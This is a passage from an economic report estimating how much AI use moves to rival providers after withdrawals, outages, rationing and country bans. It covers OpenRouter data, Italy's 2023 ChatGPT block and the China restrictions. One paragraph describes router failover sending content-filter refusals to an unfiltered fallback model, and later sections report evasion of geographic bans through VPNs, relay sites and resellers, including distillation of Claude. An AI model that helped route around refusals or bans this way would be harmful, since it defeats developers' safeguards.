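Surveys give much higher figures. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of chat assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 52.9% had used at least three. The first figure is close to the 80.4% of organisations with more than one model in the survey by Asoni and colleagues. But Awan and colleagues recruited mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five respondents used AI daily. Their figures would also count someone who had left ChatGPT for Claude during the six months as a user of both.

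The surveys and the Azure records are compatible, because a person can use three assistants and do nearly all their work in one. An existing account with another provider lets people switch faster when their main model becomes unavailable, but it is weak evidence of how much of their work they would move.

### Calculating where lost demand goes

Adding up the diversion ratios from a withdrawn product to every other provider gives D. Researchers who cannot observe a withdrawal can estimate these ratios with a model of how customers choose. The simplest is the *plain logit*, in which removing one option leaves the relative popularity of the others unchanged. If *s* stands for an option's share of all choices, then:

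share of A's lost demand that goes to B = s_B / (1 − s_A)

Suppose products A, B and C come from different providers and have 30%, 25% and 15% of the market. The remaining 30% is the outside option, which covers everything else customers may do. If A disappears, B receives 25/70 of its demand (35.7%), C receives 15/70 (21.4%), and the outside option receives 30/70 (42.9%). D, the share of A's demand that moves to other providers, is therefore about 0.57, provided that everyone in the outside option goes without AI.

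The plain logit predicts that customers who lose a product will move to popular products, whether or not those resemble the one they lost. Under this model, a programmer who lost a coding model would be as likely to choose a storytelling model as an equally popular coding model. A *nested logit* corrects this by grouping similar products. A parameter, σ, sets how strongly customers prefer to stay within a group. When σ is 0, the nested logit is the same as the plain logit, and as σ approaches 1, almost all customers stay in the group.

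Suppose that A and B form a group and σ is 0.78, the value that one study of OpenRouter estimated. The calculation has three steps:

1. A accounts for 30/55 of the group, so B accounts for the other 45.5%.
2. Removing A multiplies the group's weight by 0.455 to the power of (1 − σ), which is 0.84. The group's weight falls from 55 to 46.2, and all of it now belongs to B.
3. C and the outside option keep their weights of 15 and 30, so the total is 91.2. B's share is 46.2/91.2, or 50.7%.

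B gained 25.7 of the 30 percentage points that A lost, or 85.6%. The table compares this with the plain logit and with a case where A's close substitute is C.

| Where A's demand goes | Plain logit | A and B in one group | A and C in one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 35.7% | 85.6% | 8.9% |
| C | 21.4% | 4.8% | 80.4% |
| Outside option | 42.9% | 9.6% | 10.7% |
| D | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Grouping raises D because people who have a close substitute are less likely to give up. It also changes where the displaced use goes, which affects how much harm that use does. C receives 4.8% of A's demand in one grouping and 80.4% in the other, although D is nearly the same in both. That difference matters if C is an open-weight model with weak safeguards.

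In the same calculation, a joint restriction would move a smaller share of demand to other providers. If A and B both withdrew, C would receive 15/45 of their combined demand and the rest would go to the outside option. D would be 0.33, compared with 0.90 when A withdraws alone and B is its close substitute.

### Estimates from OpenRouter

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University's business school, Lisk (2026) estimated a nested logit on marketplace data. The data cover 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026 and 53 models, which handled about 95% of the tokens. Lisk put open-weight models in one group and *closed models*, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, in the other.

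The main difficulty was that most models kept their launch price throughout, and a researcher needs to see prices change to learn how customers respond to them. Changes over time within individual models made up only 0.02% of the variation in prices, and the rest was differences between models. Lisk therefore combined models into 20 broader products, such as one provider's flagship models or its cheap ones, and used each product's average price. This raised the share of variation that came from changes over time to 23%. But a product's average price can fall simply because customers choose a cheaper model within it, so some of these price changes are really changes in demand.

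Lisk dealt with this by using *instruments*, variables that should be related to price but have no other effect on demand. These were the number of rival products in the whole market and in the same group, and quality scores for the provider's other products and for rivals in the group. He also used them to help estimate σ. They predict price strongly, but the assumption that they have no other effect on demand is harder to defend. A provider with several excellent models probably has a better reputation, which could attract customers to all of its products at any price. The equation also has no separate control for each product's lasting appeal, so unmeasured differences between products could distort the result.

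The estimates suggest that a 10% price rise reduces a product's use by about 7.8%. It raises the use of another product in the same group by about 1.3% on average, and the use of a product in the other group by less than 0.1%. The same-group effect is 14.9 times as large (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 49.3). For products of equal size, dividing a rival's gain by the loss implies that roughly 16% of the lost use moves to each rival in the same group and 1% to each in the other. If the same pattern held when a model was withdrawn, most customers who lost a closed model would choose another closed model.

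The preference for staying in the group barely changed when Lisk dropped weeks in which a product's line-up of models had changed. The price response is less certain, partly because he had to assume the size of the outside option, which he set at 50% of the market. If it is one third instead, the estimated fall in use after a 10% price rise grows from 7.8% to 11%, while the contrast between groups hardly changes. But at 60% the contrast becomes unstable, and at two thirds σ rises above 1, where the model no longer makes sense.

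The same assumption affects D directly. In the plain logit example, setting the outside option to 50% and keeping the relative sizes of A, B and C would lower D from 0.57 to 0.36 without any change in the usage data. With A and B in one group, D would fall only from 0.90 to 0.84.

Lisk's model also divides AI models into only two groups, open-weight and closed. The release studies suggest that brand matters too, since Claude customers mainly moved between versions of Claude. A model with different groups might predict that the lost demand would go elsewhere.

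As a rough check from outside the marketplace, Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if its price rose by 25%. About two thirds said they would keep their plan or move to a cheaper one. Of the 24 who would leave, 14 would go to a competitor and ten would stop using AI tools, which implies a D of 0.58 when counted in people. Its closeness to the 0.57 in the logit example is a coincidence. The answers are hypothetical, and it seems doubtful that so many regular users would give up AI over a price rise when free assistants are available.

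### The rise of open-weight models

Lisk's data end just before a large change in which models OpenRouter's customers use. Demirer and colleagues report that open-weight models handled about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and 45% in August. The share was back at 25% by December, after Grok Code Fast 1 and other closed models from xAI became popular. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter's own report with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts the late-2025 share higher, at about a third, and describes roughly 30% as the current equilibrium.

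That equilibrium had ended by June 2026, when the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an AI-written summary of a company announcement, gives their share as 71.7% for November, up from 26.8% a year earlier. Open-weight models also have a majority on at least one router besides OpenRouter, the cloud company Vercel's AI Gateway, where they handled 56% of tokens in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

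Chinese developers account for much of the growth. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies on OpenRouter sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025, but more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, peaking at 46%. An OpenRouter analyst told Quartz that open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones. The shift to Chinese models began months before the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's top models in June 2026, so anyone estimating how much use the withdrawal displaced has to subtract the growth that was already under way.

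Closed models can lose share even if customers keep using them. Weekly use in Lisk's data was 9.9 trillion tokens at the end of February 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the platform's total at 210 trillion by late November. If closed models had 30% of that, they handled about 63 trillion tokens, roughly six times the February total for all models in Lisk's data. Much of the open-weight growth may therefore be work that customers had not previously given to closed models. Because open-weight models are cheaper, their share of spending is smaller than their share of tokens.

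Use of a single model can swing widely from week to week. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December show that weekly use of the leading model, an open-weight one from DeepSeek, fell 28%, or about 30 trillion tokens, to 77.8 trillion. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so the cause was probably something other than a restriction, such as a large customer finishing a job or choosing another model. Displacement from a small restriction would be hard to detect amid changes of this size. Lambert, who compiles such data, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

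Even so, the figures show that open-weight models are now good enough for much commercial work. A customer who loses a closed model has more acceptable open-weight substitutes than when Lisk's data began, and customers may now switch between his two groups more readily.

### Why a withdrawal may look different

OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, whereas a bank that has approved one supplier and trained its staff to use it would switch more slowly. The marketplace's data therefore probably show close to the fastest switching possible, although companies with urgent work may eventually move just as much of it to other providers.

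OpenRouter's records also don't include customers who sign up directly with a rival, so its outside option contains some use that moved to rivals. In the plain logit example, 42.9% of A's demand goes to the outside option. If half of that went to rivals' own services, D would be 0.79 instead of 0.57. The error can also run the other way if a model disappears from OpenRouter but its developer still sells it directly. Some customers who appear lost would still be using the model, and D would include neither them nor their direct purchases.

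Customers also have less choice after a withdrawal than after a release. They try a new model when they have a reason to, and can keep the old one while they test it. After a withdrawal, they have to find a replacement for work they already depend on, whether or not a good one exists. D may therefore be higher than the release studies suggest, because a withdrawal interrupts work that people already consider worth paying for, while a new model can attract work that nobody did before.

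A withdrawal removes even the customers most attached to a model, whereas a modest price rise drives away those who care least about it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of customers who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using that model in the fifth month, a far higher share than among later adopters. They suggest that these early customers had built their software around the first model that could do a particular job. Such customers may have the hardest time finding a substitute, and are the most likely to return if the model becomes available again.

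By the same figures, about 60% of even these early customers were no longer using the model in the fifth month, although no restriction had forced them to leave. Without a comparison group, a long study of a withdrawal would wrongly count some of these ordinary departures as displacement. Some customers also come back. For certain DeepSeek models, the share of early customers who were active fell, then rose again two or three months after they joined. OpenRouter's report suggests that they had tried alternatives and preferred DeepSeek, but its data did not include what customers wrote and could not confirm the reason.

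The effect of a withdrawal also depends on how many of its models the developer withdraws. If Anthropic had withdrawn only Claude 3.7 Sonnet in spring 2025, many customers would probably have gone back to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and little use would have moved to rivals. If it had withdrawn every Claude model, customers would have had to switch to another company's models or stop using AI, a choice they did not face after any of the releases.

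## Outages, rate limits and closed sign-ups

In an outage, users suddenly lose access to all of one developer's models, which didn't happen to anyone in the release studies. They still have work to do, so the next few hours are a test of how fast use can move to other providers. Usage limits and closed sign-ups are milder tests because the company still serves most of its customers.

### What a router does when a request fails

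An application that connects directly to one developer gets an error when that developer's servers fail. A router can retry the request elsewhere, which engineers call *failover*. In a guide for its customers, OpenRouter describes the process:

1. The router picks a host for the model that the customer asked for. It favours hosts with no significant outage in the last 30 seconds and, among those, the cheaper ones.
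2. If that host is down, or rejects the request because of a *rate limit* (a cap on requests in a given period), the router tries another host of the same model.
3. If every host fails, the router moves to the next model on a list that the customer wrote in advance.
4. If the last model on the list also fails, the customer gets an error.

The router switches hosts automatically, but this doesn't move use from one developer to another. If Anthropic's own servers fail while Amazon's cloud still offers the same Claude model, the customer is still using Claude. Use can move to another developer only when the router switches models, which it does only for customers who have written a list of fallback models. Even then, the next model on the list may come from the same developer.

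If a request to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fails, OpenRouter's sample configuration sends it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. OpenRouter recommends this configuration as a starting point for every project. Customers who copied it would return to Claude automatically after an outage, because each new request goes to Claude first. For these customers, the displacement ratio, D, could be close to 1 during an outage, with no lasting effect. The guide doesn't give the share of customers whose fallback list includes another developer, and D for the whole platform depends heavily on that share.

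Failover can also undo a developer's deliberate restriction. A refusal by a content filter can make the router switch models, and OpenRouter suggests an unfiltered model as the fallback. Customers may not notice the switch unless they check which model answered. The router switches only if the refusal reaches it as an error. If the model declines in its reply, the router counts the request as a success and passes the reply on. So how a developer delivers a refusal can affect how much of the refused use moves elsewhere.

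Some customers cannot use the most obvious fallback. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*, reports that no paid version of OpenAI's Astra model kept data processing inside the EU. A European company that required EU processing could not send its work to Astra. Routers can fail too. A database fault took OpenRouter down for about 50 minutes in August 2025, and its customers then needed a direct connection to another service.

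### What people did during large outages

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI's services failed around the world. The disruption lasted more than ten hours and affected ChatGPT, the video tool Sora and the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*. Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* reports that searches for DeepSeek rose 109% that day, to over 2.1 million, and searches for Claude rose 95%.

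Searches for DeepSeek rose by about 1.1 million. That shows many people thought of an alternative within hours, but searches are even weaker evidence of displacement than new accounts. Someone who searches for DeepSeek may never use it, and someone who already has the Claude app can move a whole day's work there without searching. Neither article gives the rivals' traffic during or after the outage.

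Even good traffic data might not reveal a lasting effect from an outage. PPC Land's *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share* cites estimates from the web analytics firm Similarweb that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 76.4% to 52.7% in the year to May 2026, or about two percentage points a month. If an outage at the start of that year had permanently moved 1% of ChatGPT's visits to rivals, ChatGPT's share would have fallen by about 0.76 points, about as much as in 12 days of the ordinary decline.

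Trading data suggest that some users stop using AI during an outage instead of switching providers. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Singapore Management University, where the research began. If investors had switched at once to an equally useful assistant, volume should not have fallen. But ChatGPT had fewer good rivals in 2023 than it has now, and some investors may only have delayed trades until the service returned. A 6% fall also seems large for a service less than a year old, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

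Outages have since become common enough to study in large numbers. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla of 471 days of US reports to Downdetector, its site for reporting service problems. Ookla counted the days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its median number of reports. Four major AI apps had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and ChatGPT for two.

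Yet Claude's share of website traffic had tripled by the time of Similarweb's June 2026 update. The frequent interruptions did not drive away enough users to stop that growth, although Claude might have grown faster without them. The disruptions clustered around surges in demand and model releases, so an outage often comes just as a new model is attracting users. Claude's share can then rise even if the outage drives some users away.

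Users have fewer alternatives when several services fail together. On 3 September 2026, Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC, xAI's Grok at 13:30, and ChatGPT shortly before 15:00, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to go down at once. A customer whose fallback list contained only these companies' models could have had no working model.

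ChatGPT's trouble started about an hour and a half after Claude's and Grok's, perhaps because their users rushed to it and overloaded it. However, OpenAI also launched Astra that day, and the companies did not identify a common cause. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no fault. Usage records for those hours from Gemini and the hosts of open-weight models could show how much use continues when several leading developers stop at the same time.

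### OpenAI closes its $200 plan

On 10 September 2026, a week after launching Astra, OpenAI stopped selling its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, reports that the halt covered new subscriptions and upgrades from cheaper plans. The plan allowed 20 times as much use as ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 during an earlier sign-up halt in November 2023. OpenAI's head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, said the $200 plan put the most strain on the company's systems and that closing it was the smallest step that would keep access broad.

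OpenAI closed its $200 plan to new subscribers because it was short of computing power. Existing subscribers kept their plans, and the company still sold its $100 Pro plan, cheaper subscriptions, API access and business accounts. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported the closure alongside pauses in some of OpenAI's training runs. The company had paused Astra in August for a different reason, its possible cyber capabilities.

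Because those other products stayed on sale, a programmer who wanted the $200 plan could stay with OpenAI by taking the $100 one, paying for extra work through the API, or waiting. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*, describes frustrated users wondering during the halt when the plan would return, which is anecdotal evidence that some people waited. Neither Keverenge nor Osmonbekov reports how many went to a rival.

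Measuring D for a halt like this is hard because the lost customers are people who had not yet signed up. D also depends on how long the study runs. Suppose 100 people would have bought the plan during the halt. Fifty take the $100 plan instead, 30 wait, 15 subscribe to a rival and five give up. During the halt, OpenAI is missing 50 customers and its rivals have gained 15, so D is 0.3. Afterward, the 30 who waited subscribe. OpenAI's loss shrinks to 20 and D rises to 0.75, though no one else has moved to a rival. These numbers are invented, but any study of closed sign-ups would have the same problem.

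OpenAI announced that it would reopen the plan on 30 September, after 20 days. The price stayed the same, but the allowance was worth about half as much as before at API prices. OpenAI argued that cheaper models and the lack of a separate limit for each five-hour period would make up for some of the difference. It later cancelled the cut and doubled the allowance of subscribers who had the lower one, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. OpenAI gives no reason there, but the shortage may have eased, or the company may have worried that its heaviest users would leave.

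### Many tokens, few customers

A small group of subscribers can account for a large part of a service's use. In spring 2026, OpenAI's $200 plan allowed 400 to 2,000 messages to GPT-5.4 every five hours in its coding tool, Codex, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5x usage limits for Codex*. Few people could type that many, so subscribers get near such limits by letting the software work through long tasks on its own.

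Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 950 use one unit each and 50 use 20 units each. The heavy users are 5% of customers but account for 1,000 of the 1,950 units, or 51%. If the company halves their allowance, it removes 500 units, about a quarter of all use, without affecting the other 95% of customers. If the heavy users then send 300 of those units to a rival but all keep their original subscriptions, D is 0.6 when measured in use, even though the company has lost no customers.

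Anthropic's weekly limits on coding subscriptions, introduced in August 2025, similarly affect only the subscribers who reach them. Someone who hits a five-hour limit can take a break or do something else, but someone who uses up a weekly allowance on the fourth day has to wait three days, which is long enough to make a second subscription worth buying. They may then keep using the second subscription after the allowance resets.

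When users reach a limit, not all of their further use goes to rivals. OpenAI advises subscribers who reach a model's limit to choose another of its models or wait, and lets many of them buy credits for more work. Users who do any of these things keep that work with OpenAI, so a limit can cause many complaints without moving much use to other developers.

### Why a shortage is a poor guide to a safety restriction

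A company that runs out of computing power is already serving as much use as it can. If a limit drives a heavy user to a rival, the company can give the freed capacity to someone else, so its total use may not fall. Dividing the rival's gain by the company's loss then gives a huge or meaningless D, because the loss is almost zero. By contrast, a company that bars a use for safety reasons turns away work it could have done.

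Customers may also have more reason to wait out rationing than a safety restriction. People usually put up with rationing because they want that particular model, and OpenAI closed its plan because Astra was so popular. Customers also had reason to expect the plan to return, since Sottiaux said the company was adding capacity. A safety restriction may apply to a model that has close rivals and may have no planned end, so more people would probably move than the patience some showed in September suggests.

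Rationing also differs from a safety rule in that it limits the amount of work people can do rather than the kind. A programmer with half the usual allowance can use it for the most important work and postpone the rest. A security researcher whose provider bars all work on software exploits must use another model or give up that work.

Rivals may be short of capacity too, which would lower D for reasons unrelated to what users want. OpenAI's computing power grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025, and the company still had to turn buyers away in 2026. A rival in the same position could not immediately take in all the users who wanted to switch. During a lasting restriction, the rival would have time to add computing power, and users would have time to test replacements and rebuild their software around them. Few users could do that in a ten-hour outage.

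## Leaving a country: Italy in 2023 and China in 2024 and 2025

When a developer blocks one country, its models keep running everywhere else, so people in the blocked country can still reach them by another route, which is impossible in a worldwide outage. This is *evasion*, as distinct from *displacement*, which is switching to a different provider.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the regulator's reasons: OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training models on it, gave out inaccurate personal information, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI restored access on 28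 April after meeting the regulator's conditions. The block was sudden and affected only Italy, so economists could use neighbouring countries as a comparison group.

### What happened to programmers' output

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with about 6,400 in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was whether a programmer published a *release*, a version of a program ready for others to download. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of a release fell by about half (1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4%) on the first two working days after the block, then returned to normal. Total activity did not change significantly, and programmers with no listed organisation showed no effect.

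The same economists have replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), in which the drop in output no longer appears. They studied more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output. Italian programmers did become less likely to close *issues*, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. The less experienced half were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the block, but the effect then shrank. One possible reason for the increase is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

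*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for beginners. The study covered 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, including all of Italy's ChatGPT block. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the block and recovered afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced programmers showed no significant change.

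Bonabi and colleagues say that the earlier study's window was too short to capture how software development works. The short window can't fully explain the different results, because they still found a fall of 8.7% when they looked only at the first week of the block. The two studies also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each programmer did in a week. The later study is the better guide to a month without ChatGPT, but the effect on beginners is still disputed.

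Evidence from another profession also suggests that the block reduced AI use. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used software that detects AI-written text to study financial analysts. During the block, Italian analysts used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Such software should also detect much of the text that rival chatbots write, so some analysts probably neither got around the block nor switched to a substitute.

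### Around the block more than to rivals

A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's location by sending their traffic through a server elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On 3 April, the first working day after the block began, searches were 52 points above that estimate on Google's 100-point scale. Over the week, they averaged 21 points above it. Tor is a network that also hides its users' locations. The number of people using unlisted entry points to Tor rose by roughly a tenth, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

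The rise in VPN searches faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people had found what they needed, although some may have given up. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* cites AtlasVPN's estimate that VPN traffic from Italy rose by 400%, but AtlasVPN sells a VPN service and had a reason to publicise a large number.

Italian social media posts about ChatGPT also mentioned VPNs more often than they advertised other chatbots. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, read a random sample of 750 posts. In 14 of them the writer admitted to using a VPN, 17 gave instructions for using one, and 11 advertised other chatbots. People who post about ChatGPT are not typical of its users, so these counts cannot show what proportion of Italians used a VPN or switched to another chatbot.

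Italians had few alternatives to ChatGPT during the block. Bonabi and colleagues note that Google did not launch Bard in the European Union until July 2023, and that Anthropic did not launch Claude in Europe until May 2024. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that both were accessible during the block, but the launch dates contradict this.

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes lines of code, did stay available. If many programmers had switched to it, output should have fallen less in projects using the programming languages it fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in others, a difference that could be due to chance. Copilot also ran on OpenAI's technology, so programmers who switched to it would still have been using an OpenAI model.

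The Italian case is of little use for estimating today's displacement ratio, D, because users in 2023 had almost no other providers to switch to. Many people now have accounts with several providers and would find it easier to open another app than to set up a VPN.

### How evasion distorts the figures

Suppose people in a country use 100 units of a developer's model, and the developer then blocks the country. The table shows two invented outcomes.

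| | Mostly evasion | Mostly displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Use that reaches the same model by another route | 60 | 10 |
| Use that moves to other providers | 10 | 60 |
| Use that stops | 30 | 30 |
| Fall in the developer's records for that country | 100 | 100 |
| Use of AI that continues in some form | 70 | 70 |
| Developer's real loss | 40 | 90 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The developer's records for that country would show the same fall of 100 in both cases. Asking people whether they still use AI would not distinguish the cases either, because 70 units continue in both. Assuming that all 70 had gone to rivals would put D at 0.7, which is nearly right in one case and almost three times the true value in the other.

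Evasion can also distort the comparison group. If the 60 evading units pass through servers in a neighbouring country that had 100 units of its own, that country appears to have 160. A study that used the neighbour for comparison would add this apparent growth of 60 to the blocked country's fall of 100, and estimate that the developer lost 160 units because of the block, when it actually lost 40.

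The GitHub studies avoid this error because they determine each programmer's country from the location on their profile. But their estimates are too small, because some programmers evade the restriction. If losing ChatGPT cut a programmer's output by 9%, but 30% of programmers under the restriction kept using it through a VPN, the average fall would be 6.3%.

Someone who evades a country block is still subject to the developer's safeguards and monitoring, though under a false location. If the developer blocked the country to keep certain people away from its model, evasion defeats that purpose, but the developer should expect displacement to other providers when the block works.

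### OpenAI closes its API to China

OpenAI had never officially offered ChatGPT in China, but software developers there could often still use its API. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed some of them to say that from 9 July it would block API traffic from unsupported places, including mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It did not give a specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* suggests that the company may have been anticipating US security rules, or worrying that Chinese companies were using its models' answers to train their own.

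Chinese developers began offering deals to OpenAI's customers almost at once. TechNode (2024) reported on 26 June that Baidu would give customers who switched as many tokens as they had been using at OpenAI, and that Alibaba was offering 22 million free tokens. Zhipu offered 150 million, according to Lu. The start-up 01.AI announced a half-price replacement plan on the evening of 25 June, according to Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* (2024). Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that nearly ten developers besides Alibaba offered discounted migration services. The offers were in place about two weeks before the block began, so customers had time to test a replacement while the old model still worked.

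On 25 June Microsoft also made an offer, publishing a guide in Chinese to moving from OpenAI's own API to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which sold OpenAI's models too. Business customers told Lu's publication, ChinaTalk, or posted publicly that they got access without difficulty. Customers who switched changed supplier but kept the same model. That fits the definition of evasion given above, although Microsoft openly allowed it and these customers had nothing to hide. A study that counted Microsoft as a rival would record displacement even though these customers were still using an OpenAI model.

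It is unknown how many customers took up any of these offers. Lu had heard few responses from customers, and noted that people discussing the news online doubted that Chinese models could immediately replace OpenAI's. Many developers in China were already connecting through VPNs or resellers, so the new block may have changed little for them. Lu argues that their willingness to put up with the cost and unreliability showed how much better they thought OpenAI's models were. That willingness also made them the customers most likely to look for another way to reach those models. The gap between Chinese and American models was wider then than it is now.

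DingTalk, a workplace messaging service, said on 26 June that it would support every language model and had already connected seven Chinese ones, but this does not show that its customers used them. Industry insiders quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, expected companies either to adopt Chinese models or to buy OpenAI's through Microsoft and other foreign suppliers, but did not estimate how many would do each.

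### Anthropic bars companies by ownership

Anthropic already refused to serve China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries registered in other countries. To stop this, Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 to exclude organisations controlled by companies in unsupported countries, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that this includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies.

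Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also said that these companies could use Claude for military purposes, or to improve competing models through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. An executive expected Anthropic to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The forecast does not cover how much rivals would gain.

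Zhipu again tried to win over the customers who lost access. Its migration plan for Claude users included 20 million free tokens and a coding plan that it advertised as three times the usage at a seventh of the price, according to Jin Daily AI Trivia's *China's AI Ban by Claude* (2025), a post on a small personal website. Customers only had to change the web address their software sent requests to.

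The closest evidence of actual switching comes from the same weak source. Jin Daily AI Trivia says that Claude had disappeared from the latest versions of ByteDance's and Tencent's coding tools by November 2025. If so, some people who had used Claude in those tools may have chosen another model from the same menu, and others may have looked for Claude elsewhere.

Evasion is better documented. KrASIA's *Anthropic’s China ban seen as low impact* (2025) reported in October that people in China were still reaching Claude through relay sites, while Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and its competitor Moonshot were trying to win over those who had lost access. The Decoder describes Ant Financial and ByteDance using cloud services, VPNs and subsidiaries in Singapore. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI developers had reached Claude through resellers. If that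 is right, the ban had not stopped the distillation it was partly meant to prevent.

Some of this use probably appears in Anthropic's records as coming from other countries. ChinaTalk notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. But Singapore is a rich city with many technology companies, so its ranking alone doesn't prove that the users were in China.

Evasion may also turn into displacement over time. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes Chinese users who lost their accounts without warning despite their precautions. Each suspension makes a Chinese model more attractive, even to someone who prefers Claude. Stricter enforcement would then reduce Chinese use of Claude and raise D.

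### Growth that was already under way

The number of Chinese models was growing before either company acted. China had more than 200 large language models when OpenAI made its announcement, and regulators had approved 117 of them for public release by March 2024, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). Baidu's smaller models were free before its offer to OpenAI's customers and stayed free afterwards. Some of the customers who joined Chinese developers that July would have done so anyway.

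An older case shows how easily a competitor's growth can be mistaken for displacement. Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, and Lu points out that Baidu's market share rose from under 60% in early 2009 to over 70% in mid-2010. But that period begins about a year before Google left, so some of the rise may have happened before the withdrawal.

Anthropic's ban did not stop American companies from buying Claude, yet Quartz's figures showed that Chinese models' share of these companies' use on OpenRouter also rose sharply by early 2026. The ban cannot have directly caused that rise. The timing also suggests causes other than the ban. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed less than half as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter at the start of 2026, four months after the ban, and overtook them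 only after February, on several occasions. Fortune (2026) attributes the popularity of Chinese models in developing countries to their combination of price and performance.

This doesn't rule out displacement inside China, where OpenRouter's figures measure AI use poorly. Anthropic's ownership rule would allow a better test. Among companies in Singapore that used Claude before September 2025, a researcher could compare those just above 50% Chinese ownership with those just below. Both groups would have seen the same new Chinese models and falling prices, so a larger shift to Chinese models among the majority-owned companies would be good evidence of displacement. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic also bars companies that Chinese owners control with a smaller stake.

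The researcher would also need to know why each company stopped using Claude. According to The Decoder, Alibaba has banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after reports that it contained hidden code to identify users in China. If Alibaba's programmers now use a Chinese model, they do so partly because of their employer's ban, so counting all of their use as displacement would make D too high.

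## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's change of supplier

Anthropic turned away customers in China, but it wanted to keep the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and refused it only two uses. The department left anyway and withdrew all the work that Anthropic was still willing to support.

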